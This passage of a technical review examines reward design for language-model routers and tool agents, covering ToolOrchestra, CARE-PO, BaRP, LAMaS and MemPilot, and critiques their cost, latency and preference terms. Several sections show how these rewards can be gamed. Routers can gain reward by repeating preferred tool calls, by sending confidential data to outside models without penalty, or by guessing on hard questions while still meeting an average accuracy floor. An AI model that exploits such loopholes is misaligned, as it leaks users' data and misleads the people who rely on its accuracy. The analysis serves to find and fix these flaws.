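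The test of new prices kept the original tools but used prices from DeepInfra, which were not part of training. Accuracy on each benchmark changed by 0.3 points or less, and cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. Su and colleagues present this as evidence that the router adapts to different prices, but the same calls would also have cost less if DeepInfra's prices were lower. The costs of the untrained routers fell too, by up to 9%. The trained router relies more on open models, whose prices vary between providers, so its cost could fall more than theirs without any change in behavior. Comparing the number of calls to each worker under both price lists would show whether the router adapted.

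### Which term saved the money?

Several parts of the reward could have reduced the router's spending. The cost term does so directly. The latency term can do so indirectly, since making fewer calls to slow, expensive models also saves money. The weights on tools may also have helped, because some of the training users prefer local models to paid services. Even a reward for success alone might have removed some unhelpful calls.

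Su and colleagues report no run without the cost term, without the latency term or with success as the only reward, in either the November 2025 paper or the longer version, so the results don't show how much of the saving each term produced. The main results don't separate the two effects either, because cost and time rise and fall together. Ranking the seven routers with the full set of tools by cost gives the same order as ranking them by time, except that two with almost equal times change places. A penalty on either cost or time would probably have reduced both.

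The closest experiment to an ablation of the cost term is a test of the router's prompt. When Su and colleagues told the trained router to ignore cost, it spent 25.7 cents per question, close to the untrained router's 27.6, and scored 39.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. The router seems to have learned to save money when prompted to, which makes it less likely that the saving came only from dropping useless calls. But this test does not show what the router would have learned without a cost term.

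Evidence from other routers does little to separate the effects of the cost and latency rewards. Liu and colleagues trained E³-ORCH with a reward for low cost but none for low latency. Yuan and colleagues use ToolOrchestra as a baseline, which tests the finished system but not the separate parts of its reward.

Other researchers could run the missing comparison, since NVIDIA has released the training code. NVIDIA also offers the trained weights for research and development on the model's download page, *Nemotron Orchestrator 8B*. Three more training runs, one without the cost term, one without the latency term and one without either, would give a first answer. Repeating each run would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

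## How user preferences interact with the cost term

ToolOrchestra's preference vector has a weight for each tool as well as for accuracy, cost and latency, because some users want to keep their data on their own machines and others want the wider coverage of a web search. Su and colleagues had a language model invent such users from lists of tools with their prices and speeds. For each user, the model wrote a plain-language instruction and a preference vector, and another model checked that the two agreed.

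One of these invented users is an employee who keeps confidential information on a company server with enough GPUs to host open models. The employee wants to avoid outside services "as much as possible". The available tools are web search, local search, the open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3. The user's preference vector gives local search and the two open models a weight of 1 and everything else, including accuracy, cost and latency, a weight of 0.

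This vector has some odd consequences, which Su and colleagues don't discuss. The next two subsections derive them from the published formula rather than from observed behavior.

### More calls earn more reward

The formula scores a preferred tool by how many times a rollout calls it. Suppose two rollouts are correct, but one calls a preferred tool once and costs 1 cent in total, while the other calls it 5 times and costs 3 cents. The tool has a weight of 1, cost has a weight of 0.5, and the other weights are 0. After rescaling, the longer rollout scores 1 for calls and 0 for cost, and the shorter one scores 0 for calls and 1 for cost. The longer rollout therefore gets a total of 1 and the shorter one 0.5, although the user gets the same answer from the longer one at three times the price.

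Raising the cost weight doesn't reliably fix this. Weights can't exceed 1, so in this example cost could at best count as much as the preferred tool. The employee has three preferred tools, and a rollout that calls each of them more than any other rollout does earns 3. Being the cheapest would add only 1, even if the employee also gave cost a weight of 1.

The reward for making more calls also doesn't stop at any fixed number, because the scale depends on the other rollouts. If the rollouts on a task make between 10 and 12 local searches, one with 12 still earns a full point more than one with 10. The limit of 50 turns, the need to end with a right answer, and any weight the user puts on cost and latency restrain the number of calls, but the employee puts no weight on cost or latency.

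### Calls to unwanted tools cost nothing

Because weights can't be negative, the formula can leave the use of a tool unrewarded but can't penalize it. Suppose one correct rollout makes four local searches, and another makes five and also sends the confidential file to o3. Under the employee's vector, the second rollout earns more. If both had made the same number of local searches, they would have earned the same reward, and training would not have discouraged the call to o3.

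A correct rollout can also get a reward of 0, the same as a wrong one, if the accuracy weight is 0 and the rollout scores lowest on every preferred item. For the employee, this always happens when the router answers correctly from its own knowledge, even though that rollout is the cheapest and, because it sends no data to anyone, the most private. If other correct rollouts on the task used local tools, training makes the direct answer less likely.

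Both problems have simple fixes. The formula already records dollars and seconds as negative numbers so that less is better, and it could record calls to unwanted tools the same way. A positive accuracy weight would separate right answers from wrong ones whenever a group contains both.

It's unclear how much harm this did. In the main tests, the router made fewer calls after training, so it didn't learn to call tools endlessly. It made more local searches, but these are also cheaper than web searches. Su and colleagues don't publish call counts for users like the employee, which would show whether the router repeated preferred calls or kept using outside services.

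### What the preference benchmark measures

Su and colleagues tested whether the router follows preferences by adding instructions to the questions in their three benchmarks. The router had not seen these instructions in training. The table shows the scores and, in parentheses, each score divided by that router's accuracy in the main tests.

| Router | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
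| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3 (0.83) | 43.2 (0.63) | 55.7 (0.77) |
| GPT-5 | 34.6 (1.63) | 62.3 (1.08) | 70.3 (1.13) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40.2 (1.16) | 63.4 (0.87) | 73.5 (0.96) |
| ToolOrchestra's router | 46.7 (1.26) | 68.4 (0.90) | 79.5 (0.99) |

Su and colleagues conclude that their router follows user preferences much better than the others. But a wrong answer scores zero even if it follows the user's preferences, so a more accurate router scores higher even if it is no better at following preferences. Per correct answer, GPT-5 scores highest on all three benchmarks. This comparison is rough, because the instructions may have changed each router's accuracy. For example, GPT-5 could have been more accurate under an instruction that kept it from delegating to GPT-5-mini.

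The metric differs from the training reward. For each question, it compares a router's calls with those of the untrained Qwen3-8B on the same question:

score for a tool = calls by the tested router / max(1, calls by Qwen3-8B)

It then multiplies each score by the user's weight and adds up the results if the answer is right. The sum has no upper limit. Suppose a user gives local search a weight of 1 and Qwen3-8B makes one local search per question. A router that answers five questions correctly with one local search each scores 5 in total, the same as a router that answers only one of the five correctly but uses five local searches on it.

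The metric therefore rewards a router for repeating calls as well as for following the user's preferences. It also doesn't penalize unwanted calls, so a router could send every file to o3 without lowering its score, provided it also called the local tools. For the employee, a better measure would be the share of tasks on which the router made no outside call, with accuracy reported separately.

The cost part of the metric divides Qwen3-8B's cost by the larger of 1 and the tested router's cost. This only makes sense if costs are positive, but the training reward records them as negative. The score also depends on the unit. At the average costs in the main tests, 27.6 cents for Qwen3-8B and 9.2 cents for the trained router, the score is 3.0 in cents but 0.276 in dollars. In dollars, the trained router would get the same score at any cost up to a dollar.

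There is clearer evidence that ToolOrchestra's router follows instructions about cost. The table shows its results with four different instructions, with cost per question.

| Instruction | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | Cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore cost | 39.2% | 79.8% | 25.7 |
| Top performance, with occasional savings | 37.7% | 77.5% | 16.4 |
| Good performance, balanced against cost | 37.1% | 76.3% | 9.2 |
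| Reasonable performance on a limited budget | 30.6% | 71.5% | 4.6 |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, moving from the limited budget to the balanced instruction costs 4.6 cents more and adds 5.7 points of accuracy. That is worth it if a mistake costs the user more than about 80 cents. Moving from the balanced instruction to ignoring cost costs another 16.5 cents and adds 2.8 points, which is worth it only if a mistake costs more than about $5.90. A user can't work out these trade-offs from the words "limited budget", so a designer who offers such instructions should publish the cost and accuracy of each.

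### CARE-PO: paying for calls by effort tier

CARE-PO, which Ye and colleagues published in November 2026, also puts the user's choice in the prompt, but defines it more precisely. It trains an agent that searches the web, opens pages, runs Python code and reads files. Every call has the same price, so the agent isn't a router among models, but the user can choose after training how strongly it should limit its calls.

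The reward is a delivered value multiplied by an efficiency factor:

reward = V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))]

The value V is 1 for a right answer. V for a wrong answer is the share of the required evidence that the agent found, multiplied by at most 0.30. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.45, which is less than any right answer earns.

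The agent's cost u is

u = charged calls / reference budget + share of evidence missing

Exact repeats of earlier calls count twice. The reference budget is an estimate of how many calls the task needs. A judge model sets it by taking a successful attempt from an existing dataset and reducing it to the essential steps, and a separate prompt is used to check the result. Ye and colleagues trained on 300 tasks with budgets of 3 to 5 calls, while the original attempts had used 7 to 12.

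Ye and colleagues fix the budget before training, whereas OTC's standard can tighten during training. If the estimate is wrong, the agent gets too much or too little pressure to cut costs, but it is never pushed to raise them.

The user chooses a low or high effort tier with a tag in the prompt. The low tag comes with an instruction to prefer fewer calls and stop once the evidence is sufficient. The high tag allows extra calls that are likely to improve confidence or fill gaps. In training, the tier also sets γ, which controls how strongly the reward responds to saving and overspending. With the paper's price factor of 1.5, γ is 1.5 at the low tier, 1 without a tag and 0.67 at the high tier. The table shows the reward for a correct answer with all the evidence on a task with a budget of four calls.

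| Calls | Low tier | No tag | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

If we ignore the partial credit for wrong answers, a fifth call is worth making at the low tier if it multiplies the chance of success by at least 1.22, for example by raising it from 50% to 61%. At the high tier, a rise from 50% to 55% is enough.

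The tier also changes the incentive to guess. A right answer with no calls is scored as if it had used one full budget, so it earns 1.00 at every tier. Suppose the agent is right from memory half the time, and gathering the evidence would take six calls. At the high tier, the research is worth doing if it raises accuracy to 60%, but at the low tier accuracy has to reach 73%. A user's request for low effort therefore encourages the agent to guess more, as well as to waste fewer calls.

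To keep the agent using tools, Ye and colleagues add the original successful attempt to each group of eight rollouts. If all eight fail without calling a tool, this ninth attempt raises the group's mean reward, so training discourages all eight. The ninth attempt can't receive a negative advantage, so training never discourages it.

### Results by tier

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and tested them on 165 GAIA questions, averaging three runs. They also trained each size with OTC's reward. The table gives the success rate and the number of calls per question.

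| Model size | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low | CARE-PO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% / 8.3 | 28.1% / 4.1 | 31.9% / 5.0 | 31.9% / 7.6 |
| 9 billion | 40.2% / 8.3 | 40.6% / 5.0 | 39.8% / 3.4 | 43.8% / 4.4 |
| 27 billion | 51.3% / 10.7 | 52.1% / 5.6 | 57.4% / 5.2 | 54.7% / 6.1 |

The OTC result for the largest model comes from a checkpoint saved before the model's calls fell to almost zero. With CARE-PO, calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes.

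Both tiers cut calls at every model size, and both raised the success rate at every size, except for the low tier at nine billion parameters. The high tier had a higher success rate than the low tier at only one size. With the smallest model, it made 52% more calls than the low tier and had the same success rate. With the largest, it made 18% more calls and its success rate was 2.7 points lower, a difference of four or five questions that could be due to chance.

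With the nine-billion-parameter model, over half the reduction in calls at the low tier came from fewer attempts reaching the limit of 20 calls. The share that reached it fell from 15.6% for the untrained model, where almost all of those attempts failed, to 1.4%. However, a judge model classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary. The low tier made 59% fewer calls than the untrained model but processed 67% less text, because the agent rereads every earlier result at each step.

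Ye and colleagues conclude that the two operating points come from training, not the prompt. Their ablation supports this for the overall number of calls, but less so for the difference between tiers. The tags alone made the untrained nine-billion-parameter model use 0.76 fewer calls at low effort than at high effort. This gap was 0.84 calls after training with the same reward at every tier and 1.02 after training with different rewards, so the words in the prompt could account for most of it. The success rate at the high tier was higher with different rewards (43.8%) than with the same reward (40.6%), but the difference is only about five questions.

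The low tier worked less well on short questions that the agent had not trained on. With the nine-billion-parameter model, success on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 75.8% before training to 63.2% at the low tier and 70.4% at the high tier. Each Bamboogle question needs several facts, but at the low tier the agent averaged half a call per question and mostly answered from memory. Its success rate was 43%, compared with 61% at the high tier, where it averaged 1.2 calls.

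A router could use the same reward with dollars in place of calls, but the tiers would then lose much of their effect. If a small worker costs one budget and a large one costs 100, a right answer from the large worker earns the floor of 0.50 at both tiers. Whether the user chose low or high effort, the router should therefore call the large worker only if doing so at least doubles the chance of success. For a router, the tier should probably change the floor as well as the steepness.

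### Routers that take the cost weight as an input

Router-R1 needs a separate training run for each cost weight. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained one router, BaRP, for all of them. BaRP is a small network that reads an encoding of the question and two weights that add up to 1, and picks one model. Its reward is

quality weight × score − cost weight × min(cost / cap, 1)

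For each training question, the program draws the weights at random and shows BaRP the result of only the model it picked, as in real use. Because the reward is additive, the user's weights determine how much spending a mistake is equivalent to, for costs below the cap. With a cap of one cent, a mistake counts as much as spending 4 cents if the cost weight is 0.2, and a quarter of a cent if it is 0.8.

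Raising the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered BaRP's average cost from $0.074 to $0.015 without retraining. The paper's other cost figures are far smaller, so the 80% reduction is more informative than the dollar amounts. Quality declined gradually, with the largest drops on Natural Questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This gradual change is much closer than Router-R1's abrupt one to what a user would expect when adjusting a cost weight, although BaRP has a simpler task because it makes a single call and doesn't write queries.

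Other routers leave the weight out of training. *R2-Router* (2026) predicts the quality each model would reach at several levels of spending, then searches for the model and spending level with the best weighted score. *SeqRoute* (2026) learns the long-term value of sending a query to an 8B or a 70B model, and subtracts the user's weight times the cost when it chooses. GRPO's normalization can't cancel the weight in either design, because the weight is applied only after training. But both designs need a separate score for every option, and a language model that plans several calls and writes its own queries has too many options to score separately. This is probably why ToolOrchestra and CARE-PO express preferences in words.

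A budget limits what the user can spend but doesn't specify how much a better answer is worth, so the router gains nothing by leaving money unspent. A weight on cost rewards saving on every question but doesn't limit the total bill. SeqRoute uses both, with a weight for each choice and a hard budget for the session.

The budget can also be in seconds. In *INFRAMIND* (2026), each query arrives with a deadline, and the policy receives the remaining time and the length of each model's queue before every step. Training limits the expected time, while the evaluation counts how many requests meet their deadlines. A router can stay within the limit on expected time and still miss many deadlines. For example, one that takes 5 seconds on half its queries and 15 on the rest averages 10 seconds but misses a 10-second deadline half the time. If the deadline is strict, a program outside the router has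 to stop the attempt when time runs out.

### Rules that the router cannot trade away

The employee with confidential files could express the same wish as a weight, as a limit on the number of outside calls, or as a rule that a separate program enforces. The rule is the simplest to build, because the program only needs to remove web search, o3-mini and o3 from the router's list. ToolOrchestra's router should still work with the shorter list, since it was trained with random subsets of tools.

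A weight suits cost because users are willing to trade money for accuracy, and money saved on one question can pay for a better worker on the next. Confidentiality is different because keeping ten tasks on the server doesn't make up for leaking one file. If a reward subtracted 0.3 for each outside call, the best policy would still leak the file whenever that raised the chance of a right answer by more than 30 percentage points. Even a much larger penalty only makes the leak less likely. If training reduced the chance of an outside call to 1% at each step, a router that takes eight steps per task would still make at least one on about 8% of tasks.

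Writing the rule into the prompt is not enough either. *CCTU* (2026) tested nine language models on 200 tool-use tasks with explicit constraints, and the models broke constraints in more than half the cases. They also struggled to correct themselves after detailed feedback. Each task had about seven types of constraint, so a model would probably follow a single ban more reliably. But the employee needs the ban to hold every time. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a household planning benchmark, describes blocking access to a tool as the most direct and enforceable kind of constraint.

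Several systems combine hard rules with weights by applying the rules first. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a destination that the data rules prohibit gets an infinite cost, so no weight can make it the best choice. The router then scores the remaining destinations on factors such as capability and load. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes an industrial system for outside services that follows a similar order. If no provider passes the hard checks, the system uses a predefined fallback. For the employee, the fallback could be a message that the local models can't do the task.

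Commercial routers offer the combination too. Microsoft sells a trained router that chooses among up to 18 models. The customer picks a Balanced, Quality or Cost mode and can restrict the router to an approved list, and the platform keeps data within a geographic zone. A customer with a restricted list doesn't automatically get new models when Microsoft adds them (InfoQ, 2026). That is a drawback for cost but an advantage for confidential data, since no data goes to a new model until someone approves it.

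The list should specify where each model runs as well as which model it is. Qwen3-235B can run on an outside company's server or the employee's own, and ToolOrchestra's vector would reward the call either way. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes that services also report enough about each route for users to check whether their constraints were met.

*U-Define* (2026), which studied how people set constraints for AI planners, recommends using hard constraints sparingly. It found that users treat them as non-negotiable and are more dissatisfied when a system breaks one. The employee's wording is also ambiguous. *LLM Routing as Reasoning* (2026) turns precise requests into hard constraints and vague ones into weighted preferences. "As much as possible" would presumably count as vague, even though the reason given is confidentiality. A system should ask the user before choosing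 either reading.

The employee may also not mind a web search that reveals nothing confidential. Allowing such searches requires judging each request, and *PRISM* (2025) notes that routers with a simple risk threshold can misclassify requests, which either exposes private data or sends too much work to the local device. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) points out that if a router uses the local model only for sensitive requests, anyone who sees which model answered learns which requests were sensitive. Keeping all of the employee's requests on the server avoids both problems but gives up whatever accuracy the outside models would have added on harmless questions.

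## LAMaS: rewarding speed when calls run in parallel

When a router runs some calls in parallel, two plans with the same cost can take very different amounts of time, because latency depends only on the critical path, the slowest chain of dependent calls.

Suppose a router has two plans for a question. Each plan makes four calls, and each call costs 1 cent and takes 10 seconds. In the first plan, one call solves the problem, then a second checks the solution, a third corrects it and a fourth writes the answer, which takes 40 seconds in total. In the second plan, three calls solve the problem at the same time and a fourth picks the best solution, which takes 20 seconds. Both plans cost 4 cents, and the times of their calls add up to 40 seconds, so a penalty on cost or on summed time is the same for both.

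Making a call faster helps only if the call is on the critical path. If the three solutions took 10, 6 and 3 seconds, halving the 6-second call would save the user no time.

Running more calls at once doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models that direct teams of agents. Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but its speed-up was no larger than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi K2.5's developers dealt with this in training by giving bonuses for real speed-ups and for agents that finish their tasks. They then reduced both to zero so that the final policy couldn't raise its reward by launching needless agents.

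### Minimizing time above an accuracy floor

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) penalizes the critical path directly. Its system, LAMaS, uses a small network as the router, not a language model. The router reads an encoding of the question and builds a plan of up to four layers from a fixed set of operations, such as answering directly, reasoning step by step, writing three solutions in parallel, or running code and repairing it. In the main experiments, every operation calls GPT-4o mini, which newer models have long overtaken. LAMaS therefore decides how much work to do and in what order, but not which model does it.

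Training minimizes the average of λ_t T + λ_c C, where T is the time along the critical path and C is the total cost of the calls, on the condition that average accuracy stays at or above a floor S₀. Shi and colleagues set the floor to the validation accuracy of the same router trained without a latency term. They turn the condition into a reward with an adjustable weight on correctness:

R = λ_S × S/S₀ − λ_t T − λ_c C

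S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight λ_S starts at 1 and changes after each batch:

λ_S ← max(0, λ_S + 0.01 × (1 − batch accuracy / S₀))

The accuracy weight, λ_S, rises when accuracy is below the floor and falls when accuracy is above it. The other weights are fixed at 0.005 per second and 3 per dollar, so a second of waiting counts as much as 0.17 cents. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, the trained system loses an average of 0.059 per question for time and 0.002 for money. When λ_S is 1, an extra second on a GSM8K question increases the reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about half a percentage point.

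LAMaS scales rewards using running averages over many questions, whereas GRPO scales them within a group of attempts at one question. A small difference in speed between two wrong answers therefore stays small in LAMaS instead of being inflated as it would be in GRPO.

### Charging each operation for its longest path

ToolOrchestra penalizes the clock time of a whole rollout, so it discourages every call in a slow rollout equally. LAMaS instead penalizes each operation according to the duration of the longest path that runs through it. In the plan with solutions that take 10, 6 and 3 seconds and a final call that takes 10, the longest paths through the solutions take 20, 16 and 13 seconds, so their penalties are 0.100, 0.080 and 0.065. The longest path through the final call takes 20 seconds, so its penalty is also 0.100.

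This reduces the penalty on operations that add no delay, but doesn't remove it. Dropping the 3-second call would save no time, yet LAMaS penalizes it for 13 seconds, 10 of which come from the final call.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Parallel Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), penalized latency only for the slowest operation in each layer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, adding this penalty shortened the critical path by 11% and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but it also raised the cost of the test from $0.45 to $0.99. On the other two benchmarks, it lowered both time and cost. A latency reward can therefore lead a router to make extra parallel calls to gain speed or accuracy, and the cost term has to be large enough to limit this.

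### Stopping redundant calls

The router fixes its plan before any call runs. LAMaS adds a controller, another small network, that can stop the plan early. To train it, Shi and colleagues freeze the router, run every plan to the end on the training questions, and compute the reward each would have earned by stopping after each operation. The controller learns to predict the gain from stopping. Its inputs are the share of operations finished, the share of finished outputs that agree, and a compressed encoding of the question. For math problems, outputs agree if they give the same final answer.

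When the system is in use, the controller predicts the gain each time an operation finishes. It converts this prediction into a probability and, with that probability, cancels all operations that haven't started.

This random choice makes mistakes that a fixed threshold would avoid. When the predicted gain is zero, the controller stops 50% of the time. When the predicted loss is as large as the scaling constant, it still stops 27% of the time, and three such decisions in a row would cut the plan short 61% of the time. On two benchmarks, Shi and colleagues compared the controller with an ideal one that uses the true gain. The two made the same decision 71% to 74% of the time, and the ideal controller saved about two more seconds per question.

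Agreement among the answers is also weaker evidence that they are correct than it seems, because they all come from one model and can share a mistake. On a hard question, the controller may stop early because several wrong answers match.

### Results on four benchmarks

The table compares LAMaS with MaAS, an earlier system that learns to arrange similar operations and penalizes cost but not latency. The voting baseline samples five solutions and picks the most consistent answer. HumanEval tests coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Costs are in hundredths of a cent per question, and all figures are means over three runs, with standard deviations.

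| Benchmark | System | Accuracy | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Voting | 89.86% ± 0.19 | 18.61 ± 0.09 | 10.64 ± 0.27 |
| GSM8K | MaAS | 93.36% ± 0.72 | 31.52 ± 0.78 | 48.11 ± 3.49 |
| GSM8K | LAMaS | 93.65% ± 0.41 | 7.71 ± 0.94 | 11.73 ± 1.13 |
| HumanEval | Voting | 86.26% ± 0.76 | 28.15 ± 0.13 | 20.41 ± 0.57 |
| HumanEval | MaAS | 93.38% ± 1.17 | 28.18 ± 1.21 | 47.32 ± 2.93 |
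| HumanEval | LAMaS | 95.42% ± 1.53 | 12.92 ± 1.16 | 21.00 ± 2.84 |
| MATH | Voting | 51.85% ± 1.23 | 42.41 ± 0.27 | 27.62 ± 0.41 |
| MATH | MaAS | 52.67% ± 0.82 | 65.39 ± 1.19 | 109.87 ± 5.92 |
| MATH | LAMaS | 53.29% ± 1.25 | 28.74 ± 3.05 | 28.41 ± 4.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Voting | 58.67% ± 1.21 | 14.88 ± 0.18 | 10.53 ± 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | MaAS | 65.40% ± 3.08 | 30.37 ± 2.56 | 49.12 ± 5.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | LAMaS | 66.27% ± 1.96 | 10.93 ± 1.39 | 14.81 ± 1.92 |

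LAMaS took 56% to 76% less time than MaAS and cost 54% to 76% less. Its accuracy was slightly higher on every benchmark, but the largest lead, on HumanEval, was fewer than three of 131 problems. Cost and time don't always fall together. On GSM8K, voting was slightly faster than LAMaS but cost 2.4 times as much.

Most of LAMaS's improvement over MaAS on three of the benchmarks doesn't come from the latency reward. The next table shows accuracy and seconds per question for versions of LAMaS with parts removed.

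| Version | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.65% / 11.7 | 95.42% / 21.0 | 53.29% / 28.4 | 66.27% / 14.8 |
| No controller | 93.27% / 13.8 | 95.17% / 24.5 | 53.02% / 33.5 | 66.00% / 17.9 |
| Same latency charge for every operation | 92.73% / 12.9 | 94.40% / 23.4 | 52.26% / 31.3 | 65.40% / 16.2 |
| No latency term | 93.59% / 15.8 | 95.67% / 35.6 | 53.16% / 35.3 | 66.33% / 22.5 |
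| Plain latency term only | 91.85% / 15.5 | 93.13% / 31.8 | 51.99% / 34.3 | 60.93% / 20.9 |

Without the latency term, LAMaS took 15.8 seconds on GSM8K, so the term accounts for only about four of the 36 seconds saved relative to MaAS. On HumanEval, it accounts for more than half of the saving. The rest of the saving on each benchmark must come from other differences between the systems. One is probably that MaAS makes some operations wait for others in the same layer, a dependency that the earlier version of LAMaS removed.

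Still, the latency term cut time by 19% to 41% with almost no change in accuracy. The effect grew gradually with the term's weight. On HumanEval, a weight of 0.001 cut the time from 35.6 to 23.5 seconds without lowering accuracy, and a weight of 0.05 cut it to 11.3 seconds but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

Charging every operation for the full delay made the system 9% to 12% slower and about one point less accurate. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, but they are in the same direction on all four benchmarks, so the path-based charge probably helps a little.

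No run removes only the accuracy floor. The run in the last row of the table removes the floor, the path-based charge and the controller together, and it scores 5.3 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Removing only the charge or only the controller lowers the score by less than one point, so the floor may matter there. But the reward also divides correctness by the floor, S₀. Since S₀ is about 0.66, this raises the weight on correctness by about half, and a designer could get that effect with a larger fixed weight.

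### Does an accuracy floor prevent guessing?

In principle, an accuracy floor stops a router from guessing to save time. When guessing pushes accuracy below the floor, the weight on correctness, λ_S, rises until guessing no longer increases the reward. In LAMaS, the weight rises too slowly to do this. Training on GSM8K has 264 updates, so even if accuracy stayed 5% below the floor throughout, λ_S would rise only from 1 to 1.13. Shi and colleagues report that λ_S made a small random walk near 1.0 and describe this as the intended behavior.

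On MATH, a single direct call takes 10.2 seconds and gets 50.6% right. By the published formula, with λ_S at 1 and the floor at about 53%, that call gets a reward of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the trained system. λ_S would have to reach 1.95 before the trained system's plans got a higher reward than the direct call. If the router had switched to direct calls, that would have taken about 2,000 updates, and training had 119. The floor therefore can't explain why the router kept using longer plans. A more likely reason is that the router already favored them when training began and was trained only briefly.

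Shi and colleagues also varied the floor from 95% to 105% of the reference accuracy. As the floor rose, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 94.7% to 96.2%, a difference of two problems, and time rose from 17.9 to 23.5 seconds. They conclude that the floor gives smooth control, but the formula predicts the opposite trend. Raising S₀ by 5% lowers the initial weight on correctness by about 5%, and λ_S could make up at most a third of that reduction in HumanEval's 33 updates. The trend may be due to chance or to settings that the paper doesn't give.

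A faster-moving weight can work. In *PROTEUS*, Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026) trained a router that takes an accuracy target as an input and picks one model per question. Their weight moves at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.01, over 10,000 training steps. Rates below 0.1 slowed convergence, and rates above 1.0 made the weight jump erratically. The router met every target they tested on two benchmarks. On one of them, though, it landed within five points of the target only 67% of the time. The rest of the time it must have overshot by more, which probably meant paying for accuracy that the customer hadn't asked for.

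Even when training enforces an accuracy floor, the floor applies only to the average. Suppose a router handles 100 easy and 100 hard questions with a floor of 60%, and gets 90 easy and 30 hard ones right. It could spend 10 more seconds on each easy question and get 98 right, then save 60 seconds on each hard question by guessing and get 22 right. The total is still 120 of 200, and the average time falls by 25 seconds. Once λ_S settles, the reward is an ordinary additive one and gives the router the same incentive to guess.

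A separate floor for each type of question would prevent this trade, but it would require enough questions of each type to measure accuracy, and LAMaS updates its weight from batches of only four.

An average also gives no guarantee for a particular run of requests. If a router satisfies the user with probability 0.9 on each of 100 requests, it will satisfy fewer than 90 of them about 42% of the time. To satisfy at least 90 with 95% probability, it needs a success rate of about 94%. In *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026) build in such a margin and keep adjusting the weight after deployment, raising it after every unsatisfactory reply. Their guarantee requires a fallback model known to exceed the target. The guarantee protects against an unlucky run, but it counts all requests together, so easy questions can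 make up for hard ones.

A floor also needs a reference accuracy, which LAMaS gets from an extra training run. That accuracy applies only to the model and mix of questions used in the run. If the reference router guesses on hard questions, a new router can do the same and still meet the floor.

### Noise in measured time

A provider's load, queues, rate limits and network delays can change how long the same call takes. In the earlier version of their paper, Shi and colleagues considered clock time too unreliable to train on, so they counted output tokens along the critical path instead, with one second of tool use counting as 50 tokens. In the later version, they trained on measured seconds.

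Over a whole test set, most of this noise averages out. The voting baseline always follows the same plan, and its average time varied by less than 5% between runs. LAMaS's average time and token counts both varied by 10% to 15%, so most of its variation probably comes from the plans it chose. But each training update uses only a few questions, so one slow reply can make a good plan look bad.

When calls run in parallel, the next step waits for the slowest one, so a slow reply is more likely to delay it. If a call takes 5 seconds nine times in ten and 30 seconds otherwise, it averages 7.5 seconds. Five such calls in parallel average 15.2 seconds, because at least one is slow 41% of the time. An estimate based on typical times would give 5 seconds for either one call or five, and would teach the router that extra parallel calls add no delay.

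Caching can instead make measured latency too low. When several rollouts send a provider the same text, the later ones may get faster replies even though their plans are no better. Shi and colleagues turned off response caching in their comparisons.

Token counts avoid these problems, and in the LAMaS experiments they had a correlation of 0.995 with measured time, over 16 averages from four systems and four benchmarks. But those systems all used GPT-4o mini. The time per output token differs by a factor of about 15 among the 12 models in *MemPilot*'s pool, so a router that chooses among models needs a separate estimate of that time for each model.

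MemPilot estimates a call's time as a fixed delay plus additional time for each input token, output token and image. Its developers fitted these times for each model from repeated test requests. The estimate of total time adds up the call times along the critical path and includes the time the router spends writing. By these figures, a call with 1,000 input and 200 output tokens takes 12.6 seconds on Qwen3-235B and 1.8 seconds on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both calls cost about 0.02 cents, so a cost penalty would give a router almost no reason to choose the faster model.

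MemPilot rewards low cost and low latency even when the answer is wrong. A rollout that answers without using any tools gets a task reward of −1 and no credit for saving time or money, but one that makes a quick, careless lookup can still earn that credit.

As the latency preference grows stronger, the router generally takes fewer steps, delegates less often, looks at fewer images and writes less. The paper shows this only in charts of estimated seconds, so it doesn't establish how much less time users would wait. It gives figures for the cost preference, where the loss of quality is severe. On WorldMemArena, a test of memory over long interactions, the version trained for low cost spent 86% less than the one trained for quality, but the share of answers judged correct fell from 63% to 15%.

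## Whether simpler routers do as well at the same cost

Training a router by reinforcement learning takes thousands of live calls to the models it chooses among. A nearest-neighbor router needs only a stored set of questions that those models have already answered. It turns each new question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the most similar stored questions, and picks the model that did best on them. If this works as well at the same cost, there is little reason to train a language model to route.

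### Scoring routers on recorded answers

Researchers usually test simple routers on recorded outcomes. They run every model on every question in advance and store each answer's score and cost. To test a router, they look up the result of whichever model it picks. The record also reveals the best possible choice at each cost weight. Lu and colleagues score a choice as

U = (1 − λ) × correctness − λ × scaled cost

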